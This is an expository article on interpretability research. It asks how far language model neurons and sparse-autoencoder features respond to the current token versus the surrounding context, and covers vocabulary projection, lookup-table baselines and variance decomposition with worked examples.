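# Token identity and context in what language model neurons and features represent

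## What a unit can respond to: the token, the phrase or the whole text

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes a very large number of intermediate values to predict each next token. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those values represent. A common method is to take one value, collect the passages where it is high, and label what they have in common, such as "weather" or "legal language". A unit is anything in the model that produces a single value of this kind, which is called its activation. Neurons and the features of learned dictionaries (both explained below) are units.

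Such labels are ambiguous. A unit labelled "weather" might be active wherever the token "weather" appears, including in "under the weather" and "to weather a storm", or it might be active wherever the text is about the weather, whatever words it uses. Anyone who relies on the label needs to know which, because a monitor built on a "deception" unit is of little use if the unit responds only to the word "deception". The answer depends on how much of the unit's behaviour the current token (the token at the position where one measures the activation) explains by itself, and how much depends on the text before it.

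### One sentence through a transformer

Almost all large language models today are transformers or close relatives of them. These models first replace each token with a vector, called its embedding, from a table that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. If each word is one token, "bank" gets the same embedding in "The river bank flooded" as in "The savings bank failed". Some models, such as Meta's OPT family, also add a vector for the token's position in the text. At this stage, then, the vector at "bank" depends only on the token itself and, in some models, its position.

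Each position carries its vector upward through the layers, and every layer adds its output to it. The running sum is the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly expanded to show positions and with a normalising step left out, layer $\ell$ does two things at position $t$:

$$h'_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell-1,t} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1,1},\dots,h_{\ell-1,t})$$

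$$h_{\ell,t} = h'_{\ell,t} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_{\ell,t})$$

The attention step takes in the vectors at all positions up to $t$, while the MLP (the feed-forward part of the layer) takes in only the vector at $t$.

Attention consists of several heads, and each head adds a weighted sum of the form $\sum_{s\le t} A_{t,s}\,W_O W_V h_s$. The weights $A_{t,s}$ are positive, sum to one, and come from comparing the vector at $t$ with the vector at each position $s$. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this as moving information from the residual stream of one token to that of another. If "river" comes before "bank", a head at "bank" might put most of its weight on "river" and copy part of that vector. Attention runs only backwards, so in "The bank of the river flooded" no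 unit at "bank" can register which sort of bank this is, because "river" and "flooded" come later.

Each neuron in the MLP then computes $a_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot h' + b_i)$ from the mixed vector $h'$, where $w_i$ holds the neuron's input weights, $b_i$ is a bias and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. The neuron adds $a_i v_i$ to the residual stream, where $v_i$ holds its output weights. Many newer models use gated neurons, which compute $a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i$, where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are two separate projections of $h'$. A neuron at "bank" can now be active for the combination of "bank" with something copied from "river". After the last layer, the unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, turns the vector at "bank" into a score for every possible next token, including "flooded". A final step turns the scores into probabilities.

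In a standard transformer, earlier text can reach a unit only through attention. This can happen even in the first layer, where attention comes before the MLP. Without attention in any layer, each position's vector would depend only on the same position's vector one layer down, and so on back to the embedding, so every unit would be a function of its token and position. Elhage and colleagues describe the extreme case, a transformer with no layers, which predicts the next token from the present one alone. The best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

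Some recent models have other channels. Hybrid models, the subject of *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026), also contain recurrent layers, which carry a state forward along the text. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced Engram, a module that uses the last few tokens as the key to a huge table and adds the vector stored there to the residual stream. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such lookups already in use in blocks 2 and 15 of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with keys of two to four tokens, and in block 2 of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with keys of two or three.

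### Neurons and learned features

Neurons are the obvious units to examine because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, but many can't be described by a single label. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A popular explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more things than it has neurons and so spreads each thing over several neurons. This is still a hypothesis for large models.

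If that is right, one should look for directions that cut across neurons, and the standard tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE takes an activation vector $x$ from some place in the model and rebuilds it from a few elements of a large dictionary:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\,z + b_d$$

The left-hand formula is the encoder and the right-hand one is the decoder. Each entry $z_i$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is that feature's direction. Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i$, averaged over many vectors. The squared term rewards an accurate copy of $x$, while the penalty with weight $\lambda$ pushes most features to zero on any given token. The columns of $W_d$ have length one; otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening the columns to compensate.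 Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer, using 8 billion activation vectors. Later designs enforce sparsity differently, for example by keeping only the $k$ largest activations. A transcoder is similar to an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input.

An SAE of this kind encodes one position at a time, so any dependence on earlier text that a feature shows was already in the input $x$.

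How much features improve on neurons is less settled than it seemed a few years ago. Bricken and colleagues had an annotator rate neurons and features for interpretability on a 14-point scale, without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, and the median sample of a feature's activations scored 12. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a reissue of 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, likewise found random features more interpretable and more specific than random neurons. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, could account almost fully for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B with about 200 neurons, which is as compact as an account based on SAE features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that features nearly identical to single neurons supply roughly half or more of all feature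 activations in the late layers of many transcoders, though few in early layers. Neurons compared well with features only at the neurons' highest activations, and they did badly on specific word pairs. In a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best dictionary feature was most active on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never was.

### Two accounts of an activation

Write $x_1,\dots,x_t$ for the tokens so far and $a_t$ for a unit's activation at position $t$. Whatever the unit, its activation is some function of all of them:

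$$a_t = f(x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

The token-level account holds that a far simpler function does nearly as well:

$$a_t \approx g(x_t)$$

On the context-dependent account, no $g$ fits, because activations on the same current token vary too much with the preceding text. Intermediate accounts use a function of the last $n$ tokens, $a_t \approx g_n(x_{t-n+1},\dots,x_t)$. With $n=1$ this is the token-level account, with $n=2$ the unit may respond to a pair of tokens, and with larger $n$ it can respond to phrases and eventually the whole text.

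Since $g$ is a special case of $f$, the choice between the two accounts depends only on how much error one tolerates and on which texts one measures it. For example, the token "die" is a verb in English and an article in German. A unit active only on the German article would look wholly contextual in a mixture of the two languages, but $g$ would describe it perfectly in a purely German sample.

Some units fit the token-level account. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched the OPT models for neurons that act as token detectors. They first selected neurons for which at most five tokens covered 95% of the positions where the neuron was on. They then discarded any of these tokens that turned the neuron on less than 95% of the time, and kept the neuron only if the remaining tokens still covered 95% of those positions. The 66-billion-parameter model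 has 5,351 such neurons, all in its lower half. Most respond to variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather" with and without a leading space. Similar searches for pairs and triples of tokens also found specialised neurons. The token detectors are a tiny share of the model's roughly 2.4 million neurons, though the thresholds are strict. The method also records only whether a neuron is on or off, so how strongly a detector fires could still vary with context.

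Engram retrieves the same row for "a good" wherever the phrase appears, but how strongly that row affects the residual stream depends on context. A gate computed from the residual stream scales the row before the model adds it. Chen and colleagues measured the gate's energy (the sum of its squared values) in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and found 0.0456 for "a good" in a phrase about the key to a good holiday, against 0.0008 in "there is a good and clear reason".

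Two kinds of feature often come up in this debate: context features and token-in-context features. A context feature is active on most tokens of one kind of text. Bricken and colleagues describe one for DNA, which responds to long strings of the letters A, T, C and G. A token such as "CAT" can occur inside or outside a DNA sequence, and the feature is often inactive on the first few tokens of a sequence, before there is enough text to identify it as DNA. A token-in-context feature is active on one token, or a few, in only one kind of text. Their example is a feature for "the" in mathematical prose, one of many features for "the" in different kinds of text.

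The name "context feature" can mislead, because it describes where a feature is active but not whether the current token or the surrounding text determines that activity. Bricken and colleagues also found a feature for Arabic script. Most Arabic characters are identifiable on their own, so the current token predicts that feature fairly well, and a table of tokens might describe it quite well. A table would describe the DNA feature less well, because the letters in DNA sequences also appear in other text.

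### What activates a unit, what it does and what it stands for

A one-word label for a unit tends not to distinguish what activates the unit, what the unit makes the model predict, and what concept it stands for, though these can differ. One of the token detectors found by Voita and colleagues activates on "weather". Its output weights raise the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", which are plausible next words, and lower the score of "weather" itself. More than 80% of the token detectors lower the score of the token that activates them. A researcher would label this neuron "weather" based on the text that activates it, but "patterns" based on the top-scoring word when its output weights are projected onto the vocabulary.

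The mathematical "the" feature can be read in the same two ways. Its strongest activations suggest a detector for the word "the" in mathematical text. Bricken and colleagues point out that it also raises the probability of nouns such as "denominator", and that it fires more weakly on words like "special" and "this" when a noun phrase follows. These weaker activations would look like noise if the feature were only a detector for "the", but they make sense if it predicts mathematical noun phrases.

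Saying which concept a unit stands for is a stronger claim than either. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a unit of information that can be identified across different contexts, and they require a feature's activation both to predict the concept's presence and to causally affect behaviour connected with it. In their example, the word "bank" alone does not determine the concept, but the concept of a financial institution stays much the same wherever it appears. By that standard, a unit for financial institutions should also be active on "lender", and inactive on "bank" when the word refers to a riverbank.

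A feature's written label is a poor guide to how much the feature depends on context. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) tested coffee-related features on words with and without surrounding text. One feature, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", was active mainly after "cup of" or "drank" and did not respond to "coffee" alone. Another, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", hardly changed with context.

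A unit whose activity the current token does not explain may be responding to position rather than meaning. Voita and colleagues found neurons whose activity depends largely or wholly on position in the text. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten such neurons together cover every position the model can handle. No function of the current token could predict their activity, which carries no information about what the text says.

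A feature can depend on nearby words without responding to their meaning. Bricken and colleagues report a feature that predicts the "19" in "COVID-19", which a rule about the last few tokens would be enough to do. Larger dictionaries contain a chain of features that appear to have memorised a stock phrase from software licences, "FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE". Those features depend on a good deal of earlier text, but a paraphrase of the clause would probably leave them inactive. Showing that a feature responds to meaning requires changing either the wording or the sense while keeping the other fixed, and checking which one the activation follows.

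## Reading a unit from its weights: projection onto the vocabulary

Training fixes a unit's weights, so one can study them without running the model on any text. A weight vector is an unlabelled list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, but it has the same length as each row of the embedding and unembedding matrices, and each row belongs to a known token. Projection onto the vocabulary compares a unit's weights with these rows and ranks the tokens by how well they match. The embedding projection uses the unit's input weights to suggest what the unit detects, and the unembedding projection uses its output weights to suggest what it promotes.

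### From the token to the unit

Write $e_x$ for the embedding of token $x$. The vector that reaches a neuron at position $t$ is the current token's embedding plus a remainder $r_t$, which holds everything the model has added since. Leaving normalisation aside for now, a neuron with input weights $w$ and bias $b$ receives

$$w\cdot(e_{x_t}+r_t)+b \;=\; w\cdot e_{x_t} + w\cdot r_t + b$$

The embedding projection computes the first term, $w\cdot e_x$, for every token in the vocabulary and ignores the other two. Researchers call this term the direct path because it comes from the embedding without passing through any layer. For a feature of a transcoder or a residual-stream SAE, the feature's encoder weights replace $w$. Ignoring $b$ doesn't change the order of the tokens, but it means even the top token may score too low to activate the unit.

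A toy model with two-dimensional vectors, no bias and no normalisation shows what the projection misses. The embeddings are (2, 0) for "bank", (0, 2) for "river" and (1, 1) for "loan", and a ReLU neuron has input weights (1, −1).

| Text | Embedding of last token | Attention adds | Input to neuron | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bank" | (2, 0) | nothing | 2 | 2 |
| "river" | (0, 2) | nothing | −2 | 0 |
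| "loan" | (1, 1) | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| "river bank" | (2, 0) | (−3, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| "bank loan" | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |

The projection gives the scores in the first three rows, so one would label this a "bank" neuron. Yet in "river bank" it is off at "bank", and in "bank loan" it is as active at "loan" as it is at "bank" alone. A single attention head could cause both changes. It would put all its weight on the previous word and have the matrix

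$$W_OW_V=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1.5\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

which turns the vector for "river" into (−3, 0) and leaves the vector for "bank" as it is.

An embedding projection gives each token a single score, regardless of context. It does this for any unit, even one that depends mostly on context, so a tidy list of tokens is not evidence that the unit's activation doesn't depend on the rest of the text.

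### From the unit to the next token

An active neuron adds $a v$ to the residual stream, where $a$ is its activation and $v$ its output weights. If $u_y$ is the unembedding vector of token $y$, this changes the score of $y$ as the next token by $a\,(u_y\cdot v)$. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, put the effect in terms of probabilities. If $h$ is the residual stream before the neuron adds its part, then

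$$p(y)\;\propto\;\exp(u_y\cdot h)\,\exp(a\,u_y\cdot v)$$

The product $u_y\cdot v$ ranks the whole vocabulary in the same way for every text, while the activation $a$ depends on the text and scales the neuron's effect on the logits. When $a$ is negative, which can happen both with GPT-2's activation function and in gated neurons, the top tokens on the list become less likely. The formula covers only the direct effect of the neuron's output through the unembedding. Later layers also receive that output and may cancel it or turn it into something else.

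As with the neuron that detects "weather" and promotes "patterns", we can learn little from this list about what activates the unit. Neuron 892 in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large is a more extreme case. Given a prompt about picking fruit from an apple tree, the model assigns " an" a probability of 64%. With "lemon" in place of "apple", it gives " a" a higher probability than " an". Researchers copied the activations of single neurons from the first run into the second and found that this neuron restored half of the difference between the scores of the two articles. Copying the whole MLP layer restored no more. The neuron's output weights match " an" far more closely than they match tokens such as " any" or " had". In a sample of about 10 million tokens, the model predicted " an" more often when the neuron's activation was higher, and at the highest activations " an" was always the top prediction.

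This neuron's output weights promote " an", but the neuron is active at whatever token comes before " an". In both prompts that token was "picked", so the difference in activation there must have come from earlier text, which shows that a unit can promote a single token and still depend on context.

### Normalisation and extended embeddings

Both formulas leave out a step. Before each MLP, and again before the unembedding, a transformer rescales the vector $z$ at each position. Many recent models use

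$$N(z)=\frac{\Gamma z}{r(z)}$$

where $r(z)$ is the root mean square of the entries of $z$ and $\Gamma$ is a diagonal matrix of learned gains. GPT-2 also subtracts the mean. The gains are easy to include, since one can multiply them into the unit's input weights. The factor $r(z)$ is harder because it depends on everything in the vector. If earlier layers have doubled the size of the vector at "bank", the embedding of "bank" contributes half as much to the neuron's input as it otherwise would.

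On the output side, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, omit normalisation, arguing that it changes magnitudes but not directions. That is true of dividing by $r(z)$, but the gains can change a vector's direction. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, apply the final normalisation to the output vector alone, giving the scores $W_U\,N(v)$, where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. Dividing by $r(v)$ scales every score equally, so it cannot change the ranking. The scores are still approximate because the model normalises the full residual stream, never a single unit's contribution.

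The choice of how to treat the scale before the MLP can matter a good deal, and the more readable list of top tokens is not always the more accurate one. In a one-layer model, an SAE feature is active on "is" in phrases such as "It is". Treating the scale as a constant makes "is" the top token. Accounting for how the scale changes with the input gives a list in which most of the top tokens make no sense. Yet when researchers removed parts of the model's computation, the results agreed closely with the estimates that used the changing scale and not at all with those that used a constant scale. For other features of the same model, the constant scale worked as well or better.

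Another problem is that later layers may not use the raw embeddings. Removing the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small ruins its predictions, and one hypothesis is that this layer rewrites each token into a form that the rest of the model relies on. One can allow for this by passing every token through the first MLP without any attention and projecting onto the result, the extended embedding:

$$\tilde e_x = e_x+\mathrm{MLP}_1(e_x),\qquad \text{score}(x)=w\cdot\tilde e_x$$

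Some versions keep only the MLP's output. Either way there is still just one score per token, so context stays out of the picture.

Accounting for the first MLP helps to varying degrees. One feature in the second layer of a small model activates on the apostrophe that opens a value in a Python dictionary. When the researchers projected it onto the raw embeddings, the ten top tokens were unrelated fragments such as "inex" and "immer", and the apostrophe ranked 159th out of 48,262. When they used the route through the first MLP, which they approximated as linear, several tokens that combine an equals sign or a colon with a quotation mark rose in the ranking. Those tokens also introduce values, but the apostrophe itself rose only to 102nd.

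### What the method has found in neurons

An early test, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. The paper describes a neuron's input weights as a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its output weights as a value that the layer adds when the key matches. Annotators interpreted the keys from text rather than by projection, looking for patterns in the 25 passages that most activated each of 160 neurons. In layers 1 to 9 they mostly found shallow patterns, often a shared last word. Topics were more common in the upper layers.

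They did project the values. For each neuron, they compared the top token of its output weights with the word that came next in its most activating passage. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10. Agreement then rose to 3.5% of neurons in the best layer, against 0.0004% for a token picked at random. The matches tend to involve stock phrases. One neuron's top token is "part", and 46 of the 50 passages that activate it most continue with "part", as in "owing in large part". *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the key–value description and extends the comparison to learned features.

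In the 2022 study, Geva and colleagues dropped the requirement that the top token match the next word and looked for a common theme. Annotators saw the 30 highest-scoring tokens for randomly chosen neurons and noted any pattern that covered at least four of them. In GPT-2, they could assign 37% of the tokens to some concept. One list had "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", as well as "burgers" and "sushi". Annotators also found a concept for 16% of the tokens in lists made from random vectors with the same mean and spread as real output weights. For the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55.1% for real neurons and 22.7% for random vectors. So a fair share of the patterns people see in such lists is there by chance, although in GPT-2 semantic concepts covered 24.9% of the tokens in the real lists and only 4% in the random ones.

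Dar and colleagues extended the method to input weights and to attention. They rewrite the product of a hidden state and a neuron's input weights as a product of two vectors over the vocabulary. Computing the second vector exactly requires an inverse of the embedding matrix. They use the transpose instead, which gives the scores $w\cdot e_x$, because people read only the top of the list, and the top entries under the exact inverse represent the whole vector poorly.

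They also compared the two sides of each neuron in GPT-2 medium, which uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. Some neurons have related words on both sides, such as months or organs. These examples come from the about 5% of neurons whose two top-100 lists overlap by at least 15%.

*Flash Interpretability* (Davies, 2025) processed all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B in under ten seconds. It found a "dog" neuron in layer 26, which also matches "puppy" and words for dogs in other languages, and a "California" neuron in layer 32. The method mixes the two projections by comparing input weights (those for the factor $u$ in a gated neuron) with the unembedding matrix. A match with "dog" therefore suggests that the neuron responds when the residual stream already points towards "dog" as the next token, which is different from responding to "dog" in the text.

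Davies then forced the neurons to fixed values. With the dog neuron strongly positive, the probability of "dog" after "My favourite animal is" rose above 0.9. But the California neuron had to be strongly negative to make the model continue "I live in" with "California", probably because he projected only the input weights. The effect of forcing a neuron depends on its output weights, which can point in the opposite direction.

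Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared projection with the usual method, which describes a unit by the texts that activate it. They had a language model write descriptions from each kind of evidence for thousands of neurons and SAE features in four models. The input test checked whether sentences written to fit a description activated the unit more than neutral sentences did. For neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 85.6% of the descriptions based on activating texts passed, compared with 71.2% of those based on the unembedding projection. In the output test, a judge had to use the description to pick, from three sets of generated text, the one produced while the unit was amplified, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Projection did better on this test, with 56.5% against 49.2% for features of Gemma 2's residual stream.

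Combining evidence from the text that activates a feature and the words it promotes generally gave the best results. One feature activates on sentences about business competition and promotes words related to war. Together, these suggest "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone.

### Features and their missing context

Transcoder features suit the embedding projection because their encoder weights apply directly to the MLP's input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, call the result a de-embedding. The top tokens for one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames, mostly Polish.

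To test how much one can learn this way, they tried to explain ninth-layer features using only the weights and which earlier features were active at which positions, without seeing the tokens. For one feature, the strongest contributions from the current position came from first-layer features whose de-embeddings were variants of a semicolon. Contributions from earlier positions, which arrive through attention, came from features for years, surnames and an opening bracket. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons between citations, and the top examples, such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", confirmed this. If they had used only the current position, they would have concluded that it was a semicolon feature.

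How common such features are depends on the dictionary. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from layer 15 of Pythia-410M. Among the interpretable ones, 6 of 41 transcoder features and 16 of 38 SAE features seemed to respond to one token regardless of context.

The same gap appears in a one-layer model trained on web text and code. One of its SAE features is most active on "is" in passages about religion and politics. Its projection lists "is" and other forms of "to be", but no words related to religion or politics. Information about the subject matter reaches the feature through an attention head.

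Even a clean list can mislead when a feature looks purely lexical. Another feature of that model activates on nearly every "'t", as in "doesn't", and its projection puts "'t" first, followed by misspellings such as "wont" and "didnt". Yet context has some effect on this feature. Its activation changed by 1.12 when researchers replaced the attention output with that from another text, although a linear estimate suggested that attention hardly mattered.

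Projection can also reveal things that example texts miss. A third feature seems, from its top examples, to respond only to an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark. This SAE works on the activations of the MLP neurons, so researchers first had to approximate the MLP as linear around one example to get a direction they could project. The expected token ranked first, but a Hindi letter, "ह", was also near the top. When they put the letter in a prompt, the feature activated, though more weakly.

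Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, applied both projections to every feature in SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They call a feature semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens are similar in spelling and in embedding and if its scores concentrate on a few tokens. "Token-aligned" would be a better name, since the spelling criterion favours variants of one word. About a quarter of features in Gemma 2 qualify on the output side. The share is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end.

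Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Llama 3.1 8B uses two separate matrices, and projecting features onto them gives different results. With the embedding matrix, many features qualify in the first layers and almost none after the first third of the model. With the unembedding matrix, the share of features that qualify starts near zero and passes 50% in the last layer. Using only the unembedding matrix would therefore miss nearly all the features that recognise tokens in the early layers.

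The overall share of a quarter depends heavily on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer two-thirds of the way up the model. In Gemma 2 9B, half of the features pass with looser cutoffs at the 25th percentile, and a tenth pass with stricter ones at the 75th. The pattern across layers varies less with the cutoffs.

They also removed features one at a time and measured the change in the score of each feature's top output token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 depending on the layer, compared with at most 0.13 for other features of similar size that were active at the same position. This is good evidence that the unembedding projection identifies real effects. As they acknowledge, it doesn't test the embedding projection, because removing a feature doesn't show what activated it.

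### Unfamiliar directions, short lists and phrases

Both projections assume that a layer represents tokens along the same directions as the embedding or unembedding matrix. Geva and colleagues called this assumption naive in 2020 and suggested that it fails in lower layers, where their output lists matched nothing. The dip in the middle of Gemma 2 could have the same cause, but Liu and Deng favour the explanation that many features there direct attention in the next layer. In support, they found that removing features that looked specialised for attention changed the attention pattern far more than removing comparable features did. Projection onto the vocabulary cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it produces a list of nonsense both when a direction represents a token in different coordinates and when it is unrelated to any token.

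One remedy is to translate the coordinates first. J-lens, a method from 2026, estimates how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ changes the final layer on average, at the same position and later ones. The result is a matrix $J_\ell$. As Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, explain, each token $y$ then has a direction of its own at that layer,

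$$d_\ell(y)=J_\ell^{\top}\,\Gamma^{\top}u_y$$

J-lens compares these directions with activations, but one could equally well compare them with a unit's output weights. The method would still not rely on weights alone, because estimating $J_\ell$ requires running the model on a sample of text.

These lists are easy to read selectively, because every vector has ten best tokens, however poor the match. Among the first 20 neurons in layer 13 of Llama-3.2-1B, one matches variants of "coming" with scores up to 0.31. For many of the others, the best score is around 0.08 and the tokens have nothing in common ("hazi", "unders", "Lak"). Showing only neurons like the first gives a false impression of the layer. Researchers can avoid this by sampling units at random, reporting how far the top scores stand out, and annotating random vectors alongside real ones.

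An unexpected token on a list may be noise or a real finding, and running the model on it can show which. The Hindi letter was a real finding. "Illustration", which ranked first when researchers traced the same feature through one attention head, had no apparent effect in their first trials.

Finally, many concepts have no token of their own. Davies looked for a "Dumbledore" neuron and found one for "wizard". When he forced it to a high value, the model's output named wizards as favourite characters, but not Dumbledore. Phrases are even harder to identify. At layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B, in a prompt that describes a black hole without naming it, J-lens ranks "black" eighth, but that token could equally refer to black coffee. Adding the vectors for "black" and "hole" doesn't solve this, because "hole black" would have the same sum.

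Gong and colleagues propose a more promising method called Concept Lens. It takes the high-ranking tokens as possible first words and has the model complete them into phrases. It then places each phrase in a fixed prompt, followed by an unrelated sentence about Paris, and derives a vector for the phrase from the model's activations over that sentence. Finally, it ranks the phrases by how well their vectors match the original activation. In a test on 500 ordinary words, each artificially split into two tokens, these vectors identified the right word in at least 98% of cases, compared with at most 66.8% for simpler combinations of the two tokens.

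So far the researchers have tested the method on activations, not on the weights of units. The main difficulty is finding the right phrase to test. On 2,400 prompts that hint at a concept that takes several tokens to write, the version based on J-lens ranked the right phrase in the top ten 36.6% of the time, averaged over five models, and a version based on a related lens did so 54.5% of the time. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, the rate was at least 80% in every model.

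## Predicting activations from a table of tokens

Projection scores tokens without running the model. The alternative is to run the model on a large sample of text, record a unit's activation at every position, and average the values for each token. These averages form a lookup table with one predicted activation per token. Unlike a projection, the table includes the average contribution of attention and the earlier layers. It is easy to test by predicting activations on new text and measuring the error.

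### The best prediction from the token alone

Let $a$ be the unit's activation and $x$ the current token at a random position in the sample, and let $m(x)=E[a\mid x]$ be the mean activation on $x$. For any rule $g$ that uses only the token,

$$E[(a-g(x))^2]=E[(a-m(x))^2]+E[(m(x)-g(x))^2]$$

There is no cross term because, for each token, the deviations from that token's mean average to zero. Only the last term depends on $g$, and it vanishes when $g=m$. So no token-only rule has a smaller squared error than the table of means. (Under absolute error, the best table would hold medians.)

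The error that remains is the variance of the activation within each token, averaged over tokens. By the law of total variance,

$$\mathrm{Var}(a)=\mathrm{Var}(E[a\mid x])+E[\mathrm{Var}(a\mid x)]$$

The token share of variance is the first term on the right divided by the total:

$$\eta^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[a\mid x])}{\mathrm{Var}(a)}$$

The fraction of variance the table explains is 1 if the activation depends only on the token and 0 if every token has the same mean activation. Its square root is the correlation between the table's predictions and the real activations.

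Suppose half the positions in a sample are "wait" and half are "the". The unit's activation on "the" is always 0. Its activation on "wait" is 4 in one context and 2 in another, and the two contexts are equally common.

| Token and context | Positions | Activation | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wait", context A | 25% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| "wait", context B | 25% | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| "the" | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

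The overall mean is 1.5, and each token's mean is 1.5 away from it, so the variance between tokens is 2.25. The average variance within tokens is 0.5. Token identity therefore accounts for 2.25/2.75, or about 82%, of the total variance, even though context doubles the response to "wait". The share is this high because the difference between "wait" and "the" is large whatever the context.

The token share also depends on how common each token is. If "wait" filled only 1% of the positions, the same unit would have a token share of 90%. At 90% of positions the share would be 47%, and in a sample with nothing but "wait" it would be zero. Judging how context affects the unit therefore also requires the spread within the tokens that activate it, which here is a standard deviation of 1 around a mean of 3.

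### Held-out text and rare tokens

In practice, the table's entries are estimates of the means, and these can be poor for rare tokens. A token that occurs once in the sample gets its own activation as its entry, so the table fits it perfectly whatever the unit responds to. Even if the activations were noise, a table for $V$ different tokens in $N$ positions would appear to explain about $(V-1)/(N-1)$ of the variance. With 20,000 different tokens, that is 20% for 100,000 positions and 0.2% for 10 million.

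The remedy is to build the table on some documents and test it on others, using

$$1-\frac{\sum(a-\hat m(x))^2}{\sum(a-\bar a)^2}$$

where $\hat m$ is the estimated table, $\bar a$ is the overall mean in the first set of documents, and the sums run over the second set. The result can be negative, which means that the table did worse than a constant. It is important to split by document. A surname that appears thirty times in one article appears in much the same context each time, and a split by position would put some of those occurrences on both sides.

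For a token with variance $\sigma^2$ that occurred $n$ times, the expected squared error on a new occurrence is $\sigma^2(1+1/n)$. If "wait" occurred only once, its entry is 4 or 2. The squared error on the next occurrence is then 0 or 16/4 = 4 with equal probability, so it averages 2 instead of 1. One can reduce this problem by pulling rare tokens towards the overall mean:

$$\tilde m(x)=\frac{n\,\hat m(x)+k\,\bar a}{n+k}$$

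The constant $k$ comes from further held-out text. Tokens that never occurred get $\bar a$.

### Running each token alone

One can also fill a table without a text sample by giving the model a start symbol followed by a single token, for each token in the vocabulary. Even the rarest tokens then have an entry. Because attention runs only backwards, activations at the first position depend on the first token alone in every layer (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026, *Deep Latents, Long Memory*). Such a table contains no context from other words, unlike a table of means, which reflects the contexts in which each token usually appears.

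Researchers who want a single vector per word have used both approaches. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a 2020 method that averages a word's vectors over many sentences and a 2024 method, Model2Vec, that passes each vocabulary item through the model by itself.

On ordinary text, the isolated table can't have a smaller squared error than the true means. If "wait" on its own gave an activation of 2, using that value would lower the explained share in the example from 82% to 64%. The isolated table may also score poorly only because the beginning of a text is unusual. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, note that attention heads often put all their weight on the start symbol, which nearly switches them off. In one GPT-2 medium model, the vector that the median head copies from the start symbol is 19.4 times smaller than the average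 for other tokens. The start symbol is therefore a fairly neutral context, but the same head may copy a large vector in the middle of a text.

Any table should exclude the position of the start symbol. Voita and colleagues left it out of their search for token detectors because it accounts for most of the activations of many neurons. For such a neuron, the start symbol alone could push the token share close to 1, even though it carries no content.

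### Longer keys and patterns

An n-gram table extends this by storing a mean for each sequence of $n$ tokens. Adding earlier tokens to the key can only raise the true share, and the increase measures what those tokens contribute. If the activation on "wait" is 4 after "please" and 2 after "can't", a table of pairs raises the share from 82% to 100%. Filling such a table takes a lot of text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, most of which will never appear in the sample.

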